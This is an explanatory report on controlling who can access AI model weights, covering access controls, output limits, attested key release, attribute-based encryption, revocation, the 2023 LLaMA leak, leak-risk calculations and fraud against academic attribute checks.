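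For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people be allowed to run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. It also suggests that nobody have permanent access. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

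If two people must approve each sensitive action, a thief needs two accomplices or two stolen accounts. Cutting the list of approvers from 100 people to 20 shortens it by 80% but reduces the number of possible pairs by about 96%, from 4,950 to 190.

The worked policy required such an approval before a visiting scholar could download the virus designer. The enforcement point could hold the download and notify an approver who had no part in the application. The approver sees the scholar's name and sponsor, the model version and the destination of the files, and signs with her own hardware key. Her signature covers these details, so nobody can change the destination afterwards, and it expires after an hour. An approver who gets forty notices a day will probably stop reading them. The developer can check for this by occasionally sending a test request that she should refuse.

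Separation of duties extends the same idea to the rest of the system. Someone who can write the rule, approve the request and delete the log could misuse the system alone. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, with no "force submit" feature to skip the check. At the fourth level, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours so that an attacker with several stolen accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Logs should go to storage where the system can add entries but nobody can edit them.

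In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. It says the permission then expires automatically.

| Measure | RAND recommended for SL3 | Anthropic said it did in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of access | Nobody has permanent access | Permission times out |
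| Second person | For changes to sensitive code and for full copies | For any employee's access to the weights |
| Outgoing data | Limits on some interfaces | "Preliminary" limits on data leaving the secure environments |
| Outside companies | No third-party service has access to the weights | Partners that host its models must have equivalent controls |
| Security staff | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is more | 5.2 per cent of staff, including related roles |

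The second approval makes a single stolen account less useful, but Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that these measures had to stop. It defined them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks.

That description is from an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic, which calls the policy a voluntary framework, rewrote it in February (Anthropic, 2026). A separate section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends measures for the whole industry and is not a list of what the company does. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs.

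On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to tighten the safeguards for its weights (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic evidently does not consider its present security good enough for that model. It has also proposed legislation that would include security requirements for weights, The Decoder reports, but most of these measures remain voluntary for now.

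### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting how fast data can leave a server makes the weights slow to copy out, which gives the developer time to notice a theft. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests keeping the total output per year below about 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

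RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together these accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the 1 per cent limit for the same model. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, a four-bit version is only 250 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need about 21 years to take out that version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. The developer should therefore limit the combined total for all accounts as well as each researcher's quota.

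Output limits protect small models less well. AlphaFold 3's weights take up about one gigabyte, so a single researcher could remove a model of that size with one month's quota. A limit of 1 per cent of the weights a year would allow all users combined about 27 kilobytes a day, roughly a dozen pages of plain text. RAND concedes that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. If the virus-design model is as small as AlphaFold 3, its developer already cannot rely on output limits.

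The experts in RAND's study argued heatedly about these limits, even for large models. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic calls its own limits experimental. It expects that they will eventually be low enough to make removing the weights unnoticed very difficult, and says it has already learned how data leaves its systems by introducing them.

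### Releasing the key only to approved hardware and software

The biologist in Kampala had to keep her patient data in the country, and the developer hesitated to send her the weights. *Conditional key release* might have satisfied both of them. The developer would send an encrypted model to her institute's server, and a key service would supply the key only if the requester, the hardware and the software all passed verification.

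This requires a processor with a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts so the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read it. The processor can also produce signed evidence of what is running there (*remote attestation*). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the checks in steps 3 and 4 below. The other steps show one way to connect those checks to an access policy.

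1. The developer encrypts the weights with a file key and gives that key only to its key service. The biologist's server downloads the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The server starts the developer's approved program in the protected environment. The processor computes a *measurement*, a hash of the program and its configuration.
3. The key service sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing this number, the measurement and a new public key whose private half stays inside the environment.
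4. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement is on its list of approved programs, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check stops anyone from replaying an old report.
5. The key service asks the decision point whether this biologist may use this model on this machine. The decision point tests her attributes against the policy and returns a permit, with a duty to log the release.
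6. The key service encrypts the file key with the public key from the report. Only the protected environment can open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers the biologist's queries. When the server restarts, it has to ask for the key again.

If she changes the program so that it saves the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key service withholds the key. If her approved project has ended, the decision point denies her request even though the machine passes its check. She keeps her patient data in Kampala, and the developer never gives her a readable copy of the weights.

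The developer still has to trust several parties. The manufacturer must protect its signing keys and build sound hardware. Whoever maintains the list of approved programs must remove those with known flaws, because attestation shows which program started but not whether it is safe. A program could pass every check and still leak the weights by returning too much detail about its internal calculations. Administrators of the key service could release the key to anyone, so they need the same two-person controls as other staff with access to the weights.

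RAND sets stricter conditions. The encryption key must be created inside the protected environment and stored only there, whereas the key service above keeps its own copy. Running the key service in protected hardware would come closer to this standard. RAND's report also requires protection against physical attacks. It said that in 2024 the protected environments on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, lacked this protection. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in protected hardware, and manufacturers can fix only some of them with updates. The key service can refuse a machine whose updates are out of date, but it cannot detect whether someone has opened the case. This limitation matters more when the machine is in the requester's own building. For a level 4 model, the developer would do better to keep the machine in a building that it or a trusted partner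 guards.

The technology has matured since RAND called it "not production-ready" in mid-2024. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model and software it approves. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service. Both examples concern a provider's own servers. A server at a small institute in Kampala is harder to secure, and the institute would also have to buy suitable processors.

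*Fully homomorphic encryption* could in theory remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Bicakci describes it as several orders of magnitude too slow for language models.

### Attribute-based encryption

*Attribute-based encryption* builds the access rule into the encrypted file. In the version that John Bethencourt, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published in 2007, an authority gives each researcher a key that contains her attributes, and the developer encrypts a file under a rule. A researcher can open the file only if the attributes in her key satisfy the rule. No server has to approve the request, so the developer could put the encrypted file on a public website. Because the method is slow, the developer would encrypt the weights with an ordinary file key and use attribute-based encryption only to encrypt that key.

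Suppose the rule requires a strong identity check and a post as research staff or doctoral student. The encrypted file then carries this *access tree*:

```
AND
├── identity check = strong
└── OR
    ├── affiliation = research staff
    └── affiliation = doctoral student
```

The encryption software picks a secret number *s* and divides it among the branches. Take *s* = 5. For the AND, the software draws a random line that has the value 5 at zero, such as q(x) = 5 + 3x. The identity branch receives q(1) = 8 and the OR branch receives q(2) = 11. Two points determine a line, so anyone with both numbers can recover the secret:

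2 × 8 − 11 = 5

One number alone doesn't help, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Both branches under the OR receive the same number, 11, so either affiliation is enough. The real scheme uses very large numbers and hides each share so that only a key with the matching attribute can use it.

Two people might try to combine their keys. Suppose an administrator has passed the strong identity check but does no research, while a doctoral student has passed only a basic check. Neither can open the file alone. To stop them from opening it together, the authority builds a different random number *r* into each person's key, and the key multiplies every share by that number. Someone with both attributes and *r* = 2 gets 16 and 22, which combine to give 2 × 16 − 22 = 10, or *r* × *s*. If the administrator has *r* = 2 and the student has *r* = 3, they get 16 and 33, which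 combine to give 2 × 16 − 33 = −1. They would need 10 to use the administrator's key or 15 to use the student's.

The correct product is necessary because of the last step. Each key also has a main part, from which its holder can compute *s*(α + *r*), where α is a secret of the authority. Subtracting *r* × *s* leaves α × *s*, which unlocks the file key:

*s*(α + *r*) − *rs* = α*s*

The scheme does these sums in the exponents of very large numbers, so the researchers never see *r*, *s* or α and cannot correct for the difference between their keys. This prevents people from pooling attributes, but an eligible researcher can still give her entire key to a friend.

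Revocation is difficult because researchers already have everything they need to open the file. When a postdoc leaves, the authority cannot delete "research staff" from the key on his computer. The developer can encrypt the file again under a new rule, but then everyone else needs a new key, and the postdoc can still open any old encrypted copy he saved. The authority could put a month in each attribute, such as "research staff, December 2026", and issue new keys every month. With 500 researchers, that means 6,000 keys a year, and a departed postdoc could still open December's files with December's key.

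The method also cannot enforce much of the example policy. No server sees the decryption, so none can log it, obtain a second approval or check that the researcher confirmed the request within the past ten minutes. The authority can create a key for any combination of attributes, so it can open every file. Other versions divide this power among several authorities, but eighty universities would then have to protect master keys as well as keep their staff records up to date.

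The European standards body ETSI published specifications for attribute-based encryption in 2018. AlphaFold 3 and Hugging Face instead control weight downloads through user accounts. This seems sensible, because a developer that can keep a server online can check more up-to-date attributes and log access. Attribute-based encryption is more useful when recipients have to open files offline, or when the developer does not trust the company that stores the files.

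Once a researcher has decrypted the weights, she can send them to someone whose attributes do not satisfy the rule, just as she could after a plain download. The survey *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) covers this case, in which someone obtains a model lawfully and then redistributes it. Some of the methods it reviews scramble the weights so that the model works badly for unauthorised users, but an attacker may try to remove the scrambling. Developers can also fingerprint a model by marking each recipient's copy differently, as Google does with AlphaFold 3. Fingerprinting helps only after the developer finds or suspects a leak, and attackers may try to remove the mark too.

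### Studying weights without taking them away

Key release suits the biologist, who wants answers from a fixed program. Someone who studies how a model works needs the kind of protected environment introduced earlier. RAND describes three arrangements that allow at least some of this research without letting anyone simply copy the file. It designed them for a developer's own staff, but they could also serve outside researchers.

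In the most restrictive arrangement, the researcher calls functions that the security team has reviewed. One runs the model on her input and returns the final layer's results. Another works backwards from those results to compute how changes to the input would affect them, which is enough for some kinds of fine-tuning. The reviewers also have to look for less obvious ways to copy the weights. For example, she could obtain all of them by repeatedly calling a harmless-looking function that returns any single weight on request.

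A server with limited output gives her more freedom. She can upload any code she likes, but the server returns results at a fixed slow rate, which affects what she can study. If one layer of a model produces 8,192 numbers for each token and each number takes two bytes, a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour can send the layer's raw results for only about 24 tokens an hour. She would have to do the analysis on the server and take away only summaries and charts.

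In an isolated room, a requester can run arbitrary code and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the work that needs the most flexibility, though costly and hard to expand. Outsiders would also have to travel to the room.

| Method | Can the researcher run her own code on the weights? | How could a usable copy get out? | What does the developer rely on? |
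|---|---|---|---|
| Plain download | Yes | She already has one | Her conduct |
| Attribute-based encryption | Yes, after decryption | She has one after decryption | The authority, then her conduct |
| Key release with attestation | No, only approved programs | Through a flaw in the hardware or the program | The manufacturer, the program and the key service |
| Reviewed functions | No | Through a function that reveals too much | The quality of the review |
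| Limited-output server | Yes | Slowly for a large model, quickly for a small one | The output limit |
| Isolated room | Yes | On a hidden device | Searches and supervision |

Research software doesn't fit easily into any of these arrangements. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings (interpretability) require full access to the weights. The developer would have to adapt the tools or bring researchers into the isolated room. An outsider's access also depends on how much access employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders for whom he has proposed "employee-like access". If a company lets most employees work only through hardened interfaces, it can offer evaluators the same interfaces without giving them a copy of the weights.

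For the virus designer, an isolated room or a set of reviewed functions looks safer than a limited-output server, because the file may be small. A person could also inspect every result before it leaves, which works for a few charts a week but not for thousands of files.

A university laboratory that developed such a model probably could not afford most of these measures. RAND's minimum of two dozen security staff may exceed the laboratory's entire headcount. The laboratory would do better to place the model with a host that already has these controls, then make sure no copies remain on its students' laptops.

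## Expiry, revocation and copies that cannot be recalled

After a developer grants a researcher access to model weights, the researcher may change jobs, finish her project or break her agreement. The developer then needs to end her access. It can do this within minutes if the weights are on its own servers, but it cannot revoke access to a plain copy on her computer.

### Four things that can end

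Suppose a postdoc at University X uses one model on the developer's servers, has downloaded another, and leaves for a company on 30 June. Four things could then end, and different people control them.

| What ends | In the postdoc's case | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | His job at University X | He or the university |
| The credential | The signed statement that he is research staff | The university, or the expiry date |
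| The grant | Permission to use one model and download the other | The developer |
| Possession | The weight files on his laptop | Whoever controls the laptop |

These often end at different times. If he had lost the phone that holds his credential in May, the university would have needed to cancel the credential even though he still worked there. If his project had closed early, the developer would have needed to end the grant even though his credential was still valid. On 30 June only his employment has ended, and the other three continue until somebody or something stops them.

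Under the GA4GH visa standard, a system must not grant new access based on an expired visa. Existing access can outlast the visa, because the system only has to start removing it by the expiry time or shortly afterwards.

GA4GH's example passport also shows two ways to tie a grant to a job. For one dataset, the grant carries a condition like the one in the chemist's visa. For another, the system behind the grant checks the researcher's affiliation separately and withdraws the grant when the affiliation ends. The condition seems safer for weights because the developer denies access if the faculty visa doesn't arrive, whereas if the separate check breaks down, the grant remains valid and nobody notices.

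### Five ways to end access sooner

With *short expiry*, the university issues credentials that last only a day or an hour, so nobody has to announce that a researcher has left. The university has to sign new ones constantly, and each renewal can show it that she is active. Her wallet can hide this by renewing on a fixed timetable, whether or not she uses the credential. Expiry may also be the only protection available, because GA4GH's *AAI OpenID Connect Profile* allows an issuer to provide ordinary visas without any process for revoking them.

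A *status list* allows longer lifetimes. The university numbers its credentials and publishes a list with one bit for each, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. To check credential 4,711, the developer downloads the whole list, which takes up 12.5 kilobytes for 100,000 credentials, and reads that position. The university cannot tell which entry the developer wanted, whereas if the developer asked about one credential at a time, the university would learn who was using the model. However, two services that see the same credential number can link their records. A developer that keeps the number can go on checking it for as long as the university maintains the entry, and so find out when a former user loses his job.

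The university can also send an *event notice* when a researcher's status changes. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft specification, defines a revocation request as an ordinary web message and covers services whose users log in through an outside identity provider, as the chemist does through her university. A notice can arrive within seconds, but the university must record which services each researcher uses to know where to send it. The developer also learns when people leave the university, even if they haven't logged in for months. The notice should therefore contain an identifier that only this developer receives and omit the reason for the change, which might be a dismissal or an illness. Notices can also get lost, so credentials still need an expiry date.

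*Periodic re-verification* covers facts that nobody sends notices about, such as whether a project still needs the model or a sponsor still supervises the visitor. The developer might require a new login every month and a confirmation from the sponsor every six months. Each round takes people's time and collects more data about them. Software can do part of this in the background. One older kind of GA4GH visa becomes invalid after an hour unless the recipient confirms it with the issuer. The recipient may check at most once an hour, and the issuer learns from each check that somebody is still relying on the visa. GA4GH proposes to drop this kind of visa.

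Permissions for background checks can last far longer than the developer needs them. Jisc's *Revoking ORCID Tokens* mentions 20-year tokens, which are digital permissions that let a service use a researcher's ORCID record. It describes a workaround in which an institution swaps such a token for one that lasts an hour, then lets the new one expire. A developer that looked at an ORCID profile once, to decide an application, should give up its permission the same day.

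*Session termination* stops use already under way. NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings* lists an address where software can send requests to revoke a token. Revoking a token ends the session early only if the model server checks at each query whether the token has been revoked. Otherwise the session runs to its scheduled end, and a fine-tuning job that started before the revocation may finish and deliver its results. To close sessions selectively, the developer must record who is logged in, from which device and since when. The developer can delete these records much sooner than the download log, which it may need years later to trace a leak.

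### How long a former employee can keep access

Without revocation checks, the longest delay is the sum of three periods:

worst-case delay = attribute lag + credential lifetime + session lifetime

The attribute lag is the time the university's login server takes to reflect a change in a user's attributes. The lifetimes below are illustrative, and the lag is the longer of the two REFEDS limits on update time.

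1. On day 0 the postdoc leaves, and the personnel office records it immediately.
2. Just before day 31, the login server still lists him as faculty and issues a new 30-day credential.
3. Just before day 61, he uses that credential to start a one-day session on the hosted model.
4. On day 62 the session ends, and he cannot start another.

| Illustrative arrangement | Lag | Credential | Session | Worst case |
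|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 31 days | 30 days | 1 day | 62 days |
| Slow university, daily status list | 31 days | 1 day, the age of the list | 1 day | 33 days |
| Fast | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days |

In the second row, the status list makes the credential's 30-day lifetime irrelevant, but it cannot shorten the university's 31-day delay, because the university revokes a credential only when it knows the credential is wrong. A one-day credential would give the same 33 days. A developer whose universities are slow to update should ask them for faster updates before building a more complex revocation system.

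In the earlier example, ten of 500 researchers change jobs each month. Up to 21 former employees could have access at any time under the slow arrangement, compared with about one under the fast arrangement.

Real delays can be longer than those calculated with the formula. The REFEDS promises do not cover personnel backlogs or grace periods. If an office is 20 days behind, a 62-day delay becomes 82 days, and the developer has to decide whether someone in a grace period still counts as research staff. Over a long weekend, a promised "one working day" can take four calendar days.

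GA4GH's expiry formula, described earlier, removes the last term by requiring the whole session to end before the credential expires, which reduces 62 days to 61. If a decision depends on several credentials, the earliest expiry applies to all. A one-year project approval combined with an eight-day affiliation visa therefore allows at most eight days of access.

These delays matter most for hosted models and for encrypted models that need a key from the developer. The program that holds the key should discard it after perhaps 24 hours and request it again, because a server that never restarts could otherwise run the model indefinitely. Unencrypted weights take minutes or hours to download, so even the three-day arrangement gives a departing employee plenty of time to copy them. Once he has a copy, revocation can only stop him from downloading a new version.

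### The LLaMA leak

The best-known case of weights becoming public after being given to approved researchers is Meta's LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence. It said it would decide case by case whether to grant access to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. Meta wanted researchers without large computers to be able to study such models.

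A week later, on Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to switch off.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes as shawwn, told The Verge that the torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, but that among the partly downloaded files he found a working link to Meta's server. Meta had apparently sent the link to an approved requester. He said it delivered the models at 220 megabytes a second, and he told everyone about it. Meta closed the link within two hours. About 90 minutes after that, Presser had put a complete copy on a commercial storage service and changed his download script to use it. He assumed that thousands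 of people then downloaded the models.

If his account is right, Meta's link worked for anyone who had it. Also requiring the requester's login would have stopped this second route, but not the torrent.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not stop its open research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

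Meta began requesting takedowns within days. On 20 March an agent for the company sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub about Presser's download script. GitHub applied the notice to the script and all of its copies by other users, 403 repositories in total. The notice did not cover the torrent. The script's removal may not have lasted, since the *llama-dl* page on SourcePulse, a software directory, still lists it about three years after its creation, although the listing could be out of date.

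On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, which takedowns it had tried, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment instead. They conceded that full access allows research that is harder to do on closed systems.

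Meta released more weights after that, starting with Llama 2 later in 2023, but it no longer does so for every model. The first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In August, Meta published the small Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence, and Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

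The much larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had extra safety training and met the release thresholds of Meta's risk framework. The more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

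In 2023 Meta tried to choose who could get the weights of one model. Its recent decisions are mostly about which models to release to everyone, and the October announcement describes no vetting of the people who download the weights. Under this approach, the open models' weights can't leak because they are already public, but a researcher has no way to qualify for the weights of a closed model.

### What is known about the source of the leak

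It is well established that Meta had supplied the weights to selected outsiders and that they were on a public torrent by 3 March. Presser's statement that the torrent contained a link issued by Meta is first-hand but comes from one person.

Accounts of who posted the files are conjecture. Presser believed it was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, also thought that someone with early access was the most likely source. But an approved researcher could have forwarded the link to a friend, an intruder could have taken it from her mailbox, or someone could have invented an affiliation to get it.

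Presser expected that Meta could match the link to the person who received it. None of these accounts identifies that person, so the case does not show whether better attribute checks would have helped. Such checks could have stopped an impostor, but not a real academic who decided to share the files.

### Why the number of holders matters

The first section estimated the chance of a leak among 500 recipients. In general, if each of *n* holders independently leaks the weights with probability *p* in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives:

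chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Yearly chance for each holder | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The developer can also use the formula to limit the number of holders. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a leak each year and believes that *p* is 0.001, it can have at most 51 holders. If it accepts only a 1 per cent chance, it can have at most ten.

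The number *n* includes everyone who still has a copy, whether or not their access has ended. If 120 of 500 authorised researchers leave each year, their replacements all download the model and nobody deletes their copy, 860 people have copies after three years, although an access dashboard would still show only 500 users. At *p* = 0.001, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 39 to 58 per cent over that time.

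Different holders' risks of a leak are not really independent. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly among ten laboratories, and each laboratory keeps one copy on a shared server. If leaks come only from the servers and each server has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 per cent. It would be about 10 per cent if each researcher kept a separate copy with the same risk. But giving ten people passwords probably makes a server easier to break into. If that raises each server's chance of leaking to one in 100, the chance of at least one leak is again about 10 per cent.

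Shared causes have a similar effect. Suppose nobody leaks anything in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a flaw in common server software gives each holder a 1 per cent chance of leaking. With 1,000 holders, a leak is almost certain in that tenth year, so the chance of a leak averages about 10 per cent a year. The average *p* is still 0.001, for which the independent formula gives 63 per cent. For a given average *p*, the formula therefore tends to overstate the risk when holders share causes of failure.

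The value of *p* adds more uncertainty than the independence assumption. It can't be estimated from the LLaMA case because the number of people who had the weights is not given in the accounts. Without better evidence, a developer could calculate the result for several values of *p* and check whether the release still makes sense at the worst plausible one. Releasing a level 4 model to 100 proposed recipients probably would not make sense at that value.

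### What a developer can do after a download

A licence works best against people who can be found and have something to lose. Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project about modified Llama models, and the project removed them from every weight repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project could not remove copies that other people had already made. Someone who finds leaked weights on a torrent has never signed the licence, so the developer has to rely on other rights, such as copyright. It is disputed whether copyright protects weights.

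A *deletion certificate* is a signed statement that the holder has destroyed the files. It can't prove that no copy remains, but it prompts honest people to look for forgotten ones. The form should list the files by hash and include separate questions about backups, shared servers and fine-tuned versions. A system administrator should sign it too, because the researcher may not know what the backup system has stored. In the example above, if nine out of ten departing researchers deleted their copies, the number of people with the model after three years would fall from 860 to 536, and the yearly chance of a leak from 58 to 42 per cent. That is a worthwhile improvement for a one-page form, though the people who ignore it may be more likely than average to leak.

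*Per-copy identifiers*, such as the one Google DeepMind puts in each AlphaFold 3 file, can show whose copy has leaked. They may deter leaks by recipients who would otherwise expect to remain anonymous. But the file may have been stolen from the recipient, so the identifier doesn't prove that she broke the agreement. It does justify suspending her access to other models while someone investigates.

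Takedowns make a leaked model harder to find. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that US copyright law protects a site from liability for what its users upload if the site follows the notice-and-takedown rules, so sites have a strong reason to act quickly. In the LLaMA case, Meta closed its own link in two hours and Presser replaced it in 90 minutes. A fast takedown might still have kept some casual users away, and for a dangerous model that would be worth the effort. A developer should list the hosting sites and draft the notices before it sends out the first copy.

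The developer can also refuse future access. This matters to a researcher who needs the next version, hosted computing or technical help, but not much to someone who only wanted the model he already has or who can get a similar one elsewhere. Old copies may also become easier to use. Presser estimated in 2023 that the largest LLaMA model could run on one rented data-centre processor for about $2 an hour. Muse Spark Open has more than twelve times as many parameters, and Meta says it runs on two desktop computers.

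These remedies depend on knowing who received which copy, when and under what terms. If a model's leak would be a disaster, the developer should not treat them as a substitute for keeping the weights on its own servers.

### When the developer revokes access by mistake

Faster revocation also cuts off more people by mistake. If the developer checks 500 researchers every day and one check in 10,000 wrongly shows that someone has left, about 18 people a year mistakenly lose access. REFEDS points out that personnel backlogs affect arrivals as well as departures. A postdoc whose contract the university has renewed may therefore appear to have left until someone enters the renewal.

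Removing many copies at once creates similar errors. Meta's agent reviewed only a "representative number" of the copied repositories before telling GitHub that most of them were infringing, so some of the 403 owners may have lost a repository that nobody had examined. GitHub's policy lets users file a counter-notice to get material restored if it was removed because of a mistake or misidentification.

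When a developer ends someone's access, it should tell them which record caused the decision, who issued that record and when, and how to challenge it. If the record came from a university and is wrong, only the university can correct it, so the message should name an office there. If the developer itself has accused the person of misconduct, they need the same independent review as a refused applicant. During a leak investigation, the developer may have to withhold details that would help a guilty recipient hide evidence, but it can still tell the person under investigation that their access is suspended and when it will review the case.

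The order of these steps depends on how much harm a delay could do. For hosted access, the developer can suspend first and hear the researcher afterwards, because a few days' lost work for an honest user is less serious than the harm a dishonest one could do in an afternoon. If the only problem is an unexpected change in the researcher's affiliation record, a gentler response is to block new downloads immediately but let her supervisor confirm her post before hosted access ends.

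Demands to delete a downloaded copy need more care, because a researcher who complies may destroy months of fine-tuning. While an appeal is pending, the developer could ask her to encrypt the files and have her university's security office hold the key. She can't use the model in the meantime, but if she wins, she gets the key back and her work is intact.

A successful appeal should restore the original grant, so that she does not have to apply again. The developer should also send a correction to everyone it told about the revocation, including any host that shares its exclusion list.

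## How attribute checks fail, and how to test them

Attribute checks can grant model access to someone who should not have it or refuse someone who should, and the developer rarely notices either mistake. A successful impostor looks like an ordinary researcher in the log, and many people who are wrongly refused give up without complaining. To find these mistakes, the developer has to know which parts of the system can fail and test them.

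Much of the public evidence on how attribute checks fail comes from outside AI. Criminals have spent years posing as college students to collect grants and loans, and thieves trade in university staff and student passwords. Most of them want money or cheap software, but they exploit the same attributes that a developer would rely on.

### Seven links that can break

| What goes wrong | Sign that a defender might see | Control |
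|---|---|---|
| The attribute is false | Records that contradict each other; a burst of similar applications | Evidence from a source that the requester cannot edit; a hold until someone resolves the contradiction |
| The attribute is true, but someone else is using it | A login from an unusual place; a researcher who does not recognise her own request | Phishing-resistant login; a notice to a contact found independently |
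| The attribute is out of date | Bounced email; a staff page that no longer lists the person | A short maximum age; repeated checks |
| The issuer gives out attributes too easily | Many requests from new accounts at one institution | Minimum standards for issuers; power to suspend one |
| The rule is faulty | Permits for people nobody expected; sudden growth in an exempt group | Policy tests before each change |
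| Someone steals an access token | One token in use on two networks; a download that nobody confirmed | Tokens that expire quickly and work only on the owner's device |
| A truthful requester plans harm | Use that does not fit the stated project | Hosted access with monitoring; stricter limits on downloads |

Fixing one of these failures may not fix another. A better passport check does not reveal that a postdoc left his university in June, and faster updates from the university do not stop a thief who has his password.

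### False students in real college records

Fraudsters have obtained false academic attributes from California's community colleges. The system's central office suspected that about 20 per cent of applicants were fraudulent in 2021 and 34 per cent in spring 2025, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). The fraudsters typically enrol in classes under stolen or invented identities and try to collect at least one grant payment before they disappear.

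Some fake students appear in official records. The State University of New York (SUNY, 2025) reports that enrolment at Los Angeles Pierce College fell from 7,658 to 4,937 after the college removed fake students. If the college's login server had described one of them as a "student", the attribute would have been false even though its signature was valid. A developer that accepts eduPerson's broad "student" value should at least limit it to universities with doctoral programmes.

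The colleges have had some success. Fraudsters took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid between January and March 2025, compared with just under $1.5 million reported for spring 2026. The Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected that 64 per cent of its applications were fraudulent in early 2025, and about 12 per cent a year later. A spokesperson credited the state's filters, federal support and the district's own tools, but could not single out one cause.

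Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026), from the US office that runs student grants and loans, recommends putting an account on hold as soon as warning signs appear, such as conflicting personal details or an odd change of address. Some colleges then block both registration and payments until they finish their review. A developer can likewise withhold weights while staff resolve a contradiction, without accusing the requester of anything. The hold needs a deadline, because an indefinite hold is in effect a refusal that the requester can't appeal.

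Federal Student Aid also wants colleges to confirm attendance before they release money. A developer could similarly ask requesters to use a hosted version of the model on their stated project for a few weeks before they can download the weights. This would deter people in a hurry but not patient ones, who could fake the use. *Fraud Frequently Asked Questions*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, describes fraud rings that use AI to fake attendance.

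In August 2026 the system made identity verification mandatory. *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification* (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026) set NIST's IAL2 as the standard for online checks and kept an in-person option for applicants who cannot use them. Three months later, *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* (O'Connor and McWhinney, 2026) reported on emails about a suspected fraud ring in a district near San Diego. The district brought in law enforcement and moved some online classes in person.

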